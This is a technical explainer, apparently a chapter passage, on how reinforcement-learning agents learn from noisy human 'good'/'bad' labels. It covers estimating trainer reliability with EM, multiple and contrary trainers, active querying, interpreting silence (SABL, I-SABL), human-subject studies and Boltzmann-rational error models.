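The experiment does not isolate the effect of spreading credit, because DQN-TAMER also differs from the reward-shaping agent in keeping feedback out of the reward. An even split gives the right action a third of the credit each time. Always crediting the last action would give the right action all of the credit 30 percent of the time, which is almost the same on average. With these delays, always crediting the second-to-last action would be right 60 percent of the time, so using the typical delay would assign credit more accurately than an even split.

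Arakawa and colleagues also had a small robot car learn a physical maze from a person's facial expressions. A camera system scored a happy face as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1. The system got the sign wrong about 15 percent of the time, and the car still learned the route. However, the demonstration did not include a run without feedback for comparison.

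## Estimating how reliable each trainer is

Griffith and colleagues could give Advise the correct value of C in their simulations because they had chosen it themselves, but the value for a human trainer is unknown. Yamagata and colleagues therefore designed an agent that estimates C during training by comparing the trainer's labels with what the agent has learned from the task reward. Their method also accepts labels from several trainers at once, including trainers who are usually wrong.

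### Learning C from the labels

The agent knows neither C nor which moves are optimal. If it knew the optimal moves, it could find C by counting how often the trainer was right, and if it knew C, it could use the labels to work out the optimal moves. So it guesses one, uses the guess to estimate the other, and alternates until the estimates stop changing. This procedure is called *expectation-maximization*, or EM.

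Take one move in one state, with u "good" labels and v "bad" ones. Let P₁ be the current probability that the move is optimal and P₀ the probability that it is not. A "good" is correct in the first case and a "bad" in the second, so the expected share of correct labels is

C_new = (P₁ u + P₀ v) / (u + v)

The agent puts this C into the feedback policy and multiplies the result by the reward policy to get a new P₁ for the next round. The loop starts at C = 0.5, where labels have no weight, so the first P₁ is the reward policy's probability for the move.

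Suppose that in the top middle cell the reward policy gives right a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three moves 0.1. The trainer has labeled right "good" four times and "bad" once, and has not labeled the other moves. The first round gives C = (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / 5 = 0.62. With this C, a lead of three "good" labels multiplies the odds that right is optimal by (0.62/0.38)³, or 4.3, raising them from 2.3 to 10.1. P₁ becomes 0.91, and the second round gives C = 0.75. The third gives 0.79, and the loop settles at 0.80. By then the agent is almost certain that right is optimal, so C is close to the share of "good" labels.

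The idea goes back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates how often observers make mistakes in patient records when the true answer is unknown. It describes EM as a slow but sure way to find the most likely error rates. The model gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, which would suit a lenient trainer who rarely criticizes a good move but often praises a bad one. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts the model to a program that classifies tissue slides, and uses the program's own answers to find that it tends to mistake heart for muscle.

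An estimate from one move in one state is crude. With a single label, the loop runs all the way to 1 if the label agrees with what the agent already thinks more likely than not, and to 0 if it disagrees. Yamagata and colleagues therefore average the estimates over the states and actions that the agent visits:

C ← C + α [C(s, a) − C], with α = λ(s, a) / (λ(s, a) + λ)

Here λ(s, a) is the weight of the new estimate and λ is the accumulated weight of the earlier ones. The new weight is the number of labels in the state times the sum of the absolute Q-values there. The old weight shrinks by 2 percent at each update, so the average keeps responding to new estimates. If all estimates have the same weight, each new one eventually moves C about 2 percent of the way toward itself.

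### Several trainers at once

Each trainer n gets a separate consistency Cₙ and label difference Δₙ. The agent multiplies the trainers' feedback policies, which in the shorter form of the single-optimum formula gives

π_F(a) ∝ the product over all trainers n of (Cₙ / (1 − Cₙ))^Δₙ(a)

Suppose three trainers with consistencies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 each label the action "right" once. The first presses "good" and the other two press "bad". The first label multiplies the odds that "right" is optimal, relative to an unlabeled action, by 9. The second divides them by 2.33, and the third divides them by 0.25, which multiplies them by 4. "Right" ends up about 15 times as likely to be optimal as the unlabeled action, although two of the three trainers labeled it "bad".

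Weighting each trainer's labels by the log-odds that they are correct is the weighted vote from jury theory. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that these weights remain optimal when workers skip some questions, as trainers do. The proof assumes that workers' errors are independent, so a misconception shared by three trainers would be counted three times.

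### Telling a contrary trainer from a reliable one

A trainer whose labels are correct with probability C = 0.2 is as useful as one with C = 0.8, but only if the agent knows which value C has. Four "good" labels and one "bad" label for moving right have a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.08, if moving right is optimal and C is 0.8. They have the same probability if moving right is a mistake and C is 0.2.

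Yamagata and colleagues' method uses the agent's own experience to estimate how reliable each trainer is. When the reward policy gave the action "right" a probability of 0.7, four "good" labels and one "bad" label for that action led to an estimate of C = 0.80. With one "good" and four "bad" labels, the estimate would have been 0.38 in the first round and 0.20 at the end.

At the start of training, that experience carries no information. With two moves, the reward policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the formula returns C = 0.5 whatever the labels are. With four moves, the estimate can be misleading, because each move has a probability of 0.25 and the loop treats praise for any move as probably a mistake. The four "good" labels and one "bad" label for moving right now give 0.35 in the first round and about 0.2 in the end, as if the trainer were hostile. Criticism raises the estimate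 instead. Since three of the four moves are wrong, a trainer at 0.8 who labels all four equally often would get an average estimate of about 0.65.

The weights reduce this problem. The Q-table starts at zero, so the earliest estimates get almost no weight. In the top middle cell, the four Q-values add up to 5 just after the agent first reaches the goal and to 35.2 once it has learned them all. With five labels in the cell, an estimate's weight rises from 25 to 176 between these points. But the sum of the Q-values measures only how far they have moved from zero. A cell where all four moves are worth 9 would get a slightly larger weight than this one, even though the agent's experience there gives no reason to prefer any move. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that the measure works only if the Q-values start at or near zero, and that it could be improved.

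Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) used an earlier version of the method in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* to train a wristband to choose between a low-power and a high-power way of processing its motion data. The trainers were two programs, one using infrared motion sensors and the other depth cameras, which compared the wristband's guesses about the wearer's activity with their own. The estimates of C started at 0.5 and rose as the agent learned the task. C ended only slightly higher for the cameras than for the motion sensors, a difference the designers could hardly have set in advance.

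Mistaken experience can also make a good trainer look unreliable. Suppose the reward policy gives left a probability of 0.6 after a few lucky attempts, and a reliable trainer has called left "bad" four times out of five. The loop then settles at a C of about 0.2 for that move, and the agent would treat the trainer's criticism as praise. More experience of the task corrects this error, and averaging over many states reduces its effect.

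More experience cannot correct a task reward that fails to capture what the person wants. The method measures agreement with the reward, so a trainer who objects to behavior that the reward encourages gets a low estimate of C. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that the people running the system treat a low estimate as a warning to check the reward function as well as the trainer.

### Using the trainers to check one another

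Several trainers can provide a check that does not depend on the task reward. Bonald and Combes show that one can estimate how informative each worker is from how often workers agree with one another. Suppose three trainers have consistencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first two agree on 74 percent of the moves that both label, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. To recover the consistencies, we rescale each rate so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first trainer, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and its square root, 0.8, equals 2C − 1, so C is 0.9.

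The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the first trainer's C 0.1. Replacing each of the three trainers' C with 1 − C leaves every agreement rate unchanged. Bonald and Combes therefore require workers to be better than chance on average. They also require at least three informative workers.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) uses agreement in this way for tasks where reward is rare. A trainer gains trust by agreeing with the group's weighted judgment and loses it by disagreeing, and the method assumes that more than half of the trainers are better than chance. Unlike Advise, it turns the group's judgment into a reward. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the EM approach to people who disagree about which of a language model's answers is better, estimating their reliability and the hidden true preference together.

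In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of the experts are hostile. Their method learns a reward function from experts who compare pairs of recorded attempts, along with one trust value per expert. A negative value reverses the expert's answers. With three reliable experts and one who preferred the worse attempt, the method found the right direction for the reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three hostile ones, it failed in all 200 and reversed the reliable expert's answers instead.

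Yamagata and colleagues' agent estimates each trainer's reliability using the task reward, so it does not need most trainers to be reliable and could learn from a single trainer at C = 0.2.

### Eight simulated trainers

The main test used the five-by-five Pac-Man, with eight simulated trainers whose consistencies were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labeled a fifth of the actions. Over 200 runs of 2,000 games, the average estimate for every trainer converged to the true value. The agent earned clearly more reward than plain Q-learning, and more than an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for all eight trainers.

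Assuming that every trainer has C = 0.8 wastes most of the information in such a group. On average, the trainer at 0.2 cancels the one at 0.8, 0.3 cancels 0.7, and 0.4 cancels 0.6. The trainer at 0.5 adds only noise, which leaves the guidance from the trainer at 0.9. If each trainer labels the optimal move once, the labels raise the log-odds that it is optimal by 1.1 on average, compared with 4.3 when the true values of C are used.

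The test suited the method. The oracle behind the trainers had learned the game by Q-learning from the same reward as the agent, so the two were bound to agree eventually. The trainers also made errors at the same rate in every state. Yamagata and colleagues note that a single average would miss a trainer who is unreliable only in certain situations, and propose estimating C separately for groups of states.

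### A distribution over C

The EM loop produces a single estimate of C, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Erskine and colleagues instead estimate a probability distribution over C using *variational inference*, which approximates a complicated joint distribution by several simpler ones and adjusts them in turn.

Each trainer's distribution is a *beta distribution*, whose two parameters act like counts of correct and incorrect labels. They start at 90 and 10, as if the agent had already checked 100 labels and found 90 correct. At each round, the agent adds the expected numbers of correct and incorrect labels from all states. In the earlier example, where the action "right" had a probability of 0.7, the five labels add 3.1 to the first count and 1.9 to the second. The mean moves from 0.90 to 0.89, whereas the first round of the EM loop moved the estimate from 0.5 to 0.62. Because the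 method pools the labels from every state, a single label can no longer push an estimate to 0 or 1.

The starting belief also resolves the early ambiguity between a reliable trainer and a contrary one, since the agent takes labels at face value until the evidence points the other way. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) found that starting from a similar assumption, that most annotators are consistent, gave better results than the best of 30 random starts. However, the agent adapts slowly to hostile trainers. If a trainer's true C is 0.3, the agent interprets that trainer's labels backwards until the two counts become equal, which takes about 200 labels even if the agent already knows which moves are optimal.

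Erskine and colleagues tested the estimation in Pac-Man with trainers whose consistency, C, was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that estimated C did well with all of them, while agents that assumed 0.8 did poorly when that was wrong. The best result came from assuming 0.8 when the true value was 0.8. Estimating C can therefore work less well than knowing it, and a designer who can measure a trainer's consistency beforehand should use the measured value.

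### Choosing which actions to ask about

The agent can also save the trainers' time by choosing which actions to ask about. After each game, Erskine and colleagues' agent uses both the labels and its own experience to calculate the probability that each action it took was optimal, then asks the trainers only about the most uncertain ones.

Ordinary entropy is a poor measure of that uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question it is highest at a probability of 0.5, but an agent that knows nothing about four moves gives each a probability of 0.25. The agent would then ask about a half-settled move before one it knows nothing about. Erskine and colleagues rescale the probability p of an action, with N actions available, before taking the entropy:

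p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

With four moves, p = 0.25 becomes p′ = 0.5, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. p = 0.5 becomes p′ = 0.75, with an entropy of 0.81 bits, and p = 0.84 becomes p′ = 0.94, with an entropy of 0.33 bits.

They compared this rule with queries about randomly chosen actions and with plain Q-learning without a trainer. The games had four trainers, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and they used one map with many safe routes and three with increasingly narrow passages that the agent must go through. The last task was to choose insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. It had five trainers, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, who answered about 10 percent of the time. For the games, the table gives the area under the learning curve, which is higher when the agent learns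 faster. For the patients, it gives the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed within the target range during training.

| Task | No feedback | Random queries | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, many routes | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
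| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the gain came from having feedback at all. For the simulated adult, random queries added 19.8 percentage points and choosing the queries added another 8.2. These percentages cover all 2,000 training episodes, so they reflect how fast the agent learned as well as how good its final policy was.

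Choosing the queries made almost no difference in Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, or on the easy Frozen Lake map. On the hard map it raised the score by 38 percent. Erskine and colleagues suggest that in open environments the uncertainty spreads over several acceptable actions. If two of four moves are equally good, the agent's experience will keep the probability of each near 0.5, and the rule will keep producing queries about a choice that doesn't matter.

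The trainers in these tests and the oracle behind them were all programs. In the glucose task, the oracle was an existing dosing controller. The simulated errors were random and equally common in all states, as the estimator assumes. People may err more often on difficult judgments, and their silences may carry information, but the method accounts for neither. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind language-model training, finds the same simplification in that field, where each annotator has one reliability number that stays fixed across contexts. Erskine and colleagues plan to collect labels from people.

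Other systems use different rules for when to ask. Guo and colleagues' agent stores the verdict on each action and is more likely to ask again the lower its confidence in that verdict. In a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs, it needed about a tenth as many answers as an agent that asked after every move. When the trainers' average accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.9, it also came closer to the best route, because asking after every move sometimes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent asks only when learning stalls or goes backward, within a fixed budget and with a pause after each question.

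An agent with several trainers can also choose which one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) selects a teacher for each question, assuming that every teacher's reliability is known. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates each teacher's reliability and weighs the value of a teacher's answer against its cost. Both learn a reward function from comparisons.

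## What silence means, and how human trainers behave

Advise learns only when a trainer gives feedback. If the agent moves left in the top middle cell and gets no feedback, the label difference for left stays the same. This is correct for a trainer who is as likely to stay silent after a correct move as after an incorrect one, like the oracle in the 2013 simulations. Many people are more likely to stay silent after one than the other. A dog trainer who gives treats for correct behavior and rarely scolds is also criticizing the dog whenever she withholds a treat.

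*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presents Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), an algorithm that uses this information.

### Two probabilities of silence

SABL assumes that a trainer reacts in two steps. She first judges whether the action was the right one, and her judgment is correct with probability C. She then either says what she thinks or keeps quiet. The probability that she keeps quiet is μ₊ after an action she judges right and μ₋ after an action she judges wrong. Each response then has a probability that depends on whether the action really was right:

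| Response | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | C(1−μ₊) | (1−C)(1−μ₊) |
| "Bad" | (1−C)(1−μ₋) | C(1−μ₋) |
| Silence | Cμ₊ + (1−C)μ₋ | (1−C)μ₊ + Cμ₋ |

The probability of silence has two terms because the trainer may keep quiet after judging the action correctly or after misjudging it.

A trainer with C = 0.8 might praise 90 percent of the moves she judges right but criticize only 10 percent of those she judges wrong, so that μ₊ is 0.1 and μ₋ is 0.9. After a right move she says "good" with probability 0.72, "bad" with probability 0.02, and nothing with probability 0.26. After a wrong move the probabilities are 0.18, 0.08 and 0.74. A "good" still multiplies the odds that the move is right by 4 and a "bad" divides them by 4, as in Advise, because the silence terms cancel. But silence is 2.8 times as likely after a wrong move as after a right one, so it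 divides the odds by 2.8. If the agent goes left twice and hears nothing either time, the odds for left fall by a factor of 8, compared with 4 for a single "bad".

A trainer with the opposite habit, who criticizes mistakes and stays silent after good moves, has μ₊ = 0.9 and μ₋ = 0.1. Her silence multiplies the odds that a move was right by 2.8. When μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong moves, so it doesn't change the odds. Advise corresponds to this special case, with a feedback likelihood L of 1 − μ.

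SABL also assumes one right action per state, so its result is the single-optimum formula with one extra factor:

P(a is the right action) ∝ (C/(1−C))^Δ(a) × k^n(a)

Here n(a) is the number of times the trainer stayed silent after action a, and k is the probability of silence after a right action divided by the probability of silence after a wrong one. For the trainer who mostly praises, k is 0.35.

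The extra factor would help the per-action formula even more. If a trainer only praises, she never labels the other three moves, so under that formula the praised move's probability cannot exceed 0.4. Suppose she has praised moving right three times and has stayed silent three times after each of the other moves. After rescaling, the probability for moving right is 0.40 if the silences are ignored and 0.89 if they are counted.

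Unlike Advise, SABL has no task reward and learns only from the trainer. It also uses only the last button the trainer presses after an action, so someone who presses "good" by mistake can correct the label by pressing "bad" right away. In Advise, the two presses would cancel out.

### Working out the trainer's habits

A designer seldom knows μ₊ and μ₋ in advance, so Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates them during training. Once explicit labels have shown which moves are right in some states, the agent can count how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong moves there. If she was silent after 13 of 50 right moves and 37 of 50 wrong ones, silence is about 2.8 times as likely after a wrong move (37/13). The agent can then apply that factor in states where she has given no explicit feedback.

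I-SABL does this with expectation-maximization, the procedure that Yamagata and colleagues used to estimate C. It starts from a random guess at the policy that the trainer wants and considers every pair of values for μ₊ and μ₋, weighting each pair by how probable it makes the record of feedback. In each state it then picks the action with the highest score:

score(a) = α Δ(a) + β n(a)

Up to a shared constant, α is the log-odds weight log(C/(1−C)), and β is the weighted average of log k over all the pairs. The designer still has to supply C. While the agent has little information about the trainer, the pairs under which silence suggests a correct action roughly balance those under which it suggests a wrong one, so β stays near zero and I-SABL behaves much like Advise.

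### Teaching a virtual dog to chase rats

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with people recruited online, some from a university and some from dog-training forums. Each participant taught an animated dog to protect a corn field. Every two seconds a rat came from one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The participant could reward it, punish it or do nothing, and ended the session when the dog seemed either trained or impossible to train.

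The first study compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as numbers, +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment, and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. The dog learned the right response to all twelve positions in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, compared with 17 and 19 percent with the numeric learners.

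The algorithm can use silence, but this result doesn't measure the value of doing so, because μ₊ and μ₋ were both set to 0.1. It compares learning from labels with learning from numbers. Reward loops cannot explain the gap either, since the dog's move didn't affect where the next rat appeared and there was no future praise to collect. One likely cause is repeated presses. If a trainer mistakenly pressed "reward" five times after a wrong move, the numeric learners recorded +5, and it took five single punishments to bring the average back to zero. For SABL, one punishment canceled the mistake.

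The second study tested the value of silence by comparing I-SABL with the same SABL algorithm. The dog learned all twelve responses in 50 percent of the sessions with I-SABL and in 23 percent with SABL. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the responses right, and I-SABL did better only after that. This fits how I-SABL works, since it needs explicit labels before it can interpret silence. SABL did worse here than in the first study. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the participants, who were mostly experienced dog trainers and left more of the dog's mistakes without comment. The sample is small, since only 26 of the 43 people who started this study finished training at least one dog.

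### How often people praise, punish or say nothing

The researchers classified trainers by how often they responded to correct and to incorrect moves. A *balanced* trainer responded to more than half of each. A *reward-focused* trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and fewer than half of the incorrect ones, and a *punishment-focused* trainer did the reverse. An *inactive* trainer responded to fewer than half of each. Across the two studies, they counted 93 balanced, 125 reward-focused, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive cases. The 2014 paper presents these as numbers of participants, but Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) explain in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that they are training sessions by 105 people.

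The large share of reward-focused sessions reflects who took part. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use that strategy. The 2015 paper adds experiments with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first three of these, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and 59 were reward-focused. The workers earned a bonus if the learner reached 90 percent accuracy, which may have encouraged them to comment on everything. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24 percent of sessions were reward-focused, against 10 to 14 percent without the sound, but this difference was not significant.

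Most paid workers were silent too rarely for it to matter much. A balanced trainer's silence can still be informative. For example, someone who comments on every mistake and on 60 percent of the correct moves counts as balanced, but their silence nearly always means approval.

Trainers' habits can also change within a session. In the first study, 85 percent of sessions kept one strategy throughout, and in another 7 percent the trainer moved from reward-focused to balanced. One participant described rewarding every correct move at first and then only random ones once the dog had improved. Such a change can cause errors in an algorithm that assumes a fixed meaning for silence. With k = 0.35, three "good" labels raise the odds of a move by a factor of 64, and four silences cancel that increase. If the trainer stops praising a move because the dog has learned it, the dog will unlearn it. I-SABL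 can revise its estimate as the silences accumulate, but it fits a single pair of values to the whole session.

The participants made few mistakes when they did respond. Loftin and colleagues estimate that 8.5 percent of the volunteers' labels were wrong, and 3.4 percent of the labels in the first experiment with paid workers, which would put C at about 0.92 and 0.97. Participants only had to see which side a rat came from, so these figures are probably close to the best one can expect from people.

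### When the agent misreads the silence

In experiments with simulated trainers, a wrong assumption slowed the agent's learning. On a 15 by 15 grid, the agent had to find out which of 192 possible tasks the trainer had in mind, each a combination of a goal and obstacles to avoid. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right task.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
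|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 |

Ignoring silence, as the balanced version does, more than doubled the learning time with the one-sided trainers. When the agent assumed the opposite of the trainer's habit, it usually never learned the task. The simulated trainers misjudged 5 percent of actions, and at that rate an agent that assumes a punishment-focused trainer multiplies the odds that a move is right by about 6 each time it gets no feedback. Suppose the trainer is in fact reward-focused and the agent's first move is wrong. She will most likely say nothing, so the agent counts the silence as approval and repeats the move, and she says nothing again. Each "bad" label divides the odds by 19, but she gives one on only one in ten moves, which is too seldom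 to outweigh the silences.

A designer who does not know the trainer therefore has good reason to ignore silence, as Advise does. I-SABL was close to the best choice in every row except the last, but the simulated trainers followed the model it assumes, with constant habits and random errors.

### Human labels for recorded games

The most direct test of Advise with human labels is the 2015 study by Cederborg and colleagues, which used 26 volunteers and two small Pac-Man boards. The volunteers judged recorded games instead of training a live agent. Each first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practiced on one video, then judged two five-minute videos of games that the experimenters had played until they won or died. Pac-Man paused after every move so that the volunteer could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". Everyone judged the same moves, so any difference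 between data sets came from the judges.

A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games with each set of labels, with C fixed at 0.7. The score is the average quality of the agent's policy over those games. Every agent eventually learned to win, so the score favors fast learning.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
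| Volunteers told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The oracle's feedback raised the score by 18 points on each board, while the volunteers' feedback raised it by 36 on one and 59 on the other. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the oracle to help more, but it criticized winning moves that differed from its own, and people probably accepted those moves. The oracle also gave no feedback on moves it had not encountered in training, so a difference in the number of labels may have contributed to the gap.

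The volunteers were silent after about 30 percent of the moves. To find out what silence meant, the researchers reran the learning with every silence counted as a "good" label, and again with every silence counted as "bad". Counting it as "good" improved the results on both boards. After judging the two videos, half the volunteers had also been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had made no mistake, and the other half that it could have done better. They then judged the same videos again, mirrored left to right so that they would not recognize them. Even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad", the agent learned better when it counted silence as "good".

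Counting silence as "good" may have worked better because the videos showed good play, rather than because people are silent when they are content. The experimenters had played the games in the videos, and they played far better than chance. Suppose a video shows Pac-Man going right in some state and the volunteer says nothing. At C = 0.7, counting the silence as "good" gives right a probability of 0.7 and leaves the other three moves at 0.5. This makes the agent more likely to copy the experimenters, whatever the volunteer meant, while counting the silence as "bad" drives it away from their moves. Cederborg and colleagues checked this by labeling every move in the videos "good", with no volunteer involved, and then every move "bad". The "good" labels worked significantly better. Videos of deliberately poor play would separate the two explanations, and Cederborg and colleagues call for tests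 in domains with a different balance of good and bad actions.

The instructions influenced the volunteers. Those who heard that silence meant "good" produced labels about as useful as the oracle's. They had been asked to press "correct" only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, so they probably left many acceptable moves unlabeled.

This study supports policy shaping with human labels in a small game when people have time to think between moves. It gives no evidence about how people react to a learning agent.

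### Spoken advice instead of verdicts

Training a policy shaping agent live can be frustrating. Krening and Feigh (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, asked 24 people who were not machine learning experts to train two agents by voice. The agents had to find an injured person in a grid world and take him to the exit while avoiding radiation. Both agents learned from the task reward with Bayesian Q-learning, and half of the participants trained them in the opposite order.

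The policy shaping agent took spoken verdicts such as "good job" or "that is a bad idea". Software transcribed the speech, and a classifier trained on film reviews labeled it positive or negative. The other agent took the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Its method, Newtonian Action Advice, treats each word as a push. The agent moves in that direction at once, continues for a set number of steps, and then returns to its own choices. It also stores the advice for every state it passed through and follows it on later visits until new advice replaces it.

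Participants spent less time training the advice agent, and it earned more reward and finished the task in fewer steps. The amount participants spoke did not differ significantly between the two agents. They rated the advice agent as less frustrating, more intelligent, clearer in how it used their input, quicker to respond, and better at doing the task as they intended. The slides *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) quote a participant who felt "powerless to direct future actions" with the verdicts, especially when the agent was about to jump into the radiation.

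Some of this follows from how much information a word carries, since "right" settles the choice of move. But the two agents also differed in other ways. The advice agent always obeyed, and one word lasted for several steps. In the policy shaping agent, each verdict passed through two programs that could both make errors, and then had only a probabilistic influence. Feigh and Krening describe a follow-up experiment that separates some of these differences. Another 24 people trained four agents that all took advice. One followed each word for five steps, one for a single step, one after a two-second delay, and one only with some probability, which the researchers compare to policy shaping. The five-step agent was the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most. The five-step agent also earned more reward, with less input, than the delayed and probabilistic agents. So part of the frustration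 seems to come from an agent treating an instruction only as evidence, which would annoy people whether they give advice or verdicts.

The Bayesian approach has a drawback here, because an agent that weighs a label against its own experience will sometimes do what the trainer has just criticized, and the trainer cannot see why. This weighing also protects the agent when the trainer is wrong, but that protection was rarely needed in this experiment because the grid was small and fully visible, and participants usually knew the best route. If they had been able to judge the task but not perform it, they could not have told the agent where to go. In most of the experiments in Kircher's master's thesis, advice from real people also worked better than feedback.

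Krening and Feigh also show that a simulated trainer's silence can mislead researchers. Their simulated advisor spoke at a random 20 percent of steps. When each piece of advice lasted five steps, the agent often ran into a wall and kept pushing against it for many attempts, because the advisor was no more likely to speak then than at any other time. A person would have corrected it at once. People who speak rarely tend to do so when it matters, whereas the Advise simulations give feedback with the same likelihood L at every step.

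### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

If people choose when to give feedback, an agent that prompts them for it may get more labels but learn less from each. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested this in a virtual-reality experiment with 44 people, reported in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Participants sorted crates at a workstation while a humanoid robot carried the crates back and forth. They used a pop-up to rate whether the robot had kept a sufficient distance, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For one group, the pop-up appeared after every third delivery, while the other group opened it whenever they wanted.

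The prompted group gave an average of 9.2 labels each and the unprompted group 5.2, with no credible difference in mental effort. But 93 percent of the prompted labels were positive, against 78 percent of the unprompted ones. These averages imply roughly 0.6 negative labels per person with prompts and 1.1 without, so the prompts mainly added positive labels. The unprompted labels also more closely matched people's answers to a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

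The study's design may exaggerate the difference. The prompt came just as the robot had finished a delivery, and the robot always stopped before a collision, so a distance that felt uncomfortable was still technically sufficient. No robot learned from the labels, so the effect on learning is unknown. The result is still a warning for methods like that of Erskine and colleagues, in which the agent decides which actions to ask about. Their simulated trainers judged an action the same way whether or not the agent asked, but people may judge it differently when asked.

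Prompts can also change how much feedback people give. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback* (Candon, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), 71 people played the arcade game Space Invaders with a robot that reminded them to give feedback. The wording and timing of the reminders could affect both the amount of feedback and how people felt about the robot, so a person's silence depends partly on how and when the robot asks. Silence is also ambiguous for chatbots, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that counts a user's silence as no verdict.

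A trainer who never gives feedback provides no labels for estimating their habits. Four people in the virtual-reality experiment completed the session without giving any feedback, and Coroiu and colleagues excluded them from the analysis.

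## Fixed error rates and Boltzmann rationality as models of trainer error

Advise assumes that a trainer is as likely to err on a trivial choice as on a disastrous one. With C = 0.8, the trainer mislabels one action in five, whether the agent took a slightly slower route or walked into a pit. Most research on learning from people instead assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, under which mistakes become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows.

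### Errors that shrink as the gap grows

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply Boltzmann rationality to many kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and switching a robot off. A person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). The *rationality coefficient* β is zero for someone who chooses at random and very large for someone who almost always picks the best option. When a trainer compares two actions, the formula becomes

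P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in value between them. With β = 1.386, the trainer is right 80 percent of the time when the gap is 1, 53 percent when it is 0.1, and 99.9 percent when it is 5. A fixed C of 0.8 gives 80 percent in all three cases.

In the top middle cell of the three-by-three grid, moving right is worth 10, bumping into the wall 9, and moving left 8.1. If the trainer compares each mistake with the best move, then with this β she judges the bump correctly 80 percent of the time and the move left correctly 93 percent of the time.

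For "good" and "bad" labels, Jeon and colleagues assume that the trainer compares what the robot did with what she expected. This fits MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people praise improvement. But if she expects the best move and sees it, the gap is zero, and the model predicts praise only half the time. The model therefore does not describe the trainer that Advise assumes well, since that trainer knows the best move and praises it whenever she sees it.

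### What each model needs and what it provides

Under Boltzmann rationality, the log-odds that a label is correct equal β times the difference in value between the two actions, so the model works like Advise with a separate C for each pair of actions. A fixed C doesn't require action values, but it gives every label the same weight, however bad the mistake was.

The same labels provide more information under the Boltzmann model. If the trainer compares two moves ten times and prefers the first eight times, the most likely gap is log(8/2)/1.386, or 1. If she splits five to five, the most likely gap is zero. The even split is therefore evidence that the moves are about equally good, whereas under Advise it would be no evidence at all. A single wrong answer has a probability of 0.47 when the gap is 0.1 and 0.001 when the gap is 5, so it favors the smaller gap by more than 400 to 1.

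The drawback is that the agent must infer the values from the labels, since an agent that already knew the gap between the values would not need the labels. Jeon and colleagues do this by updating a probability for every possible reward function, which is often intractable, so researchers usually approximate it.

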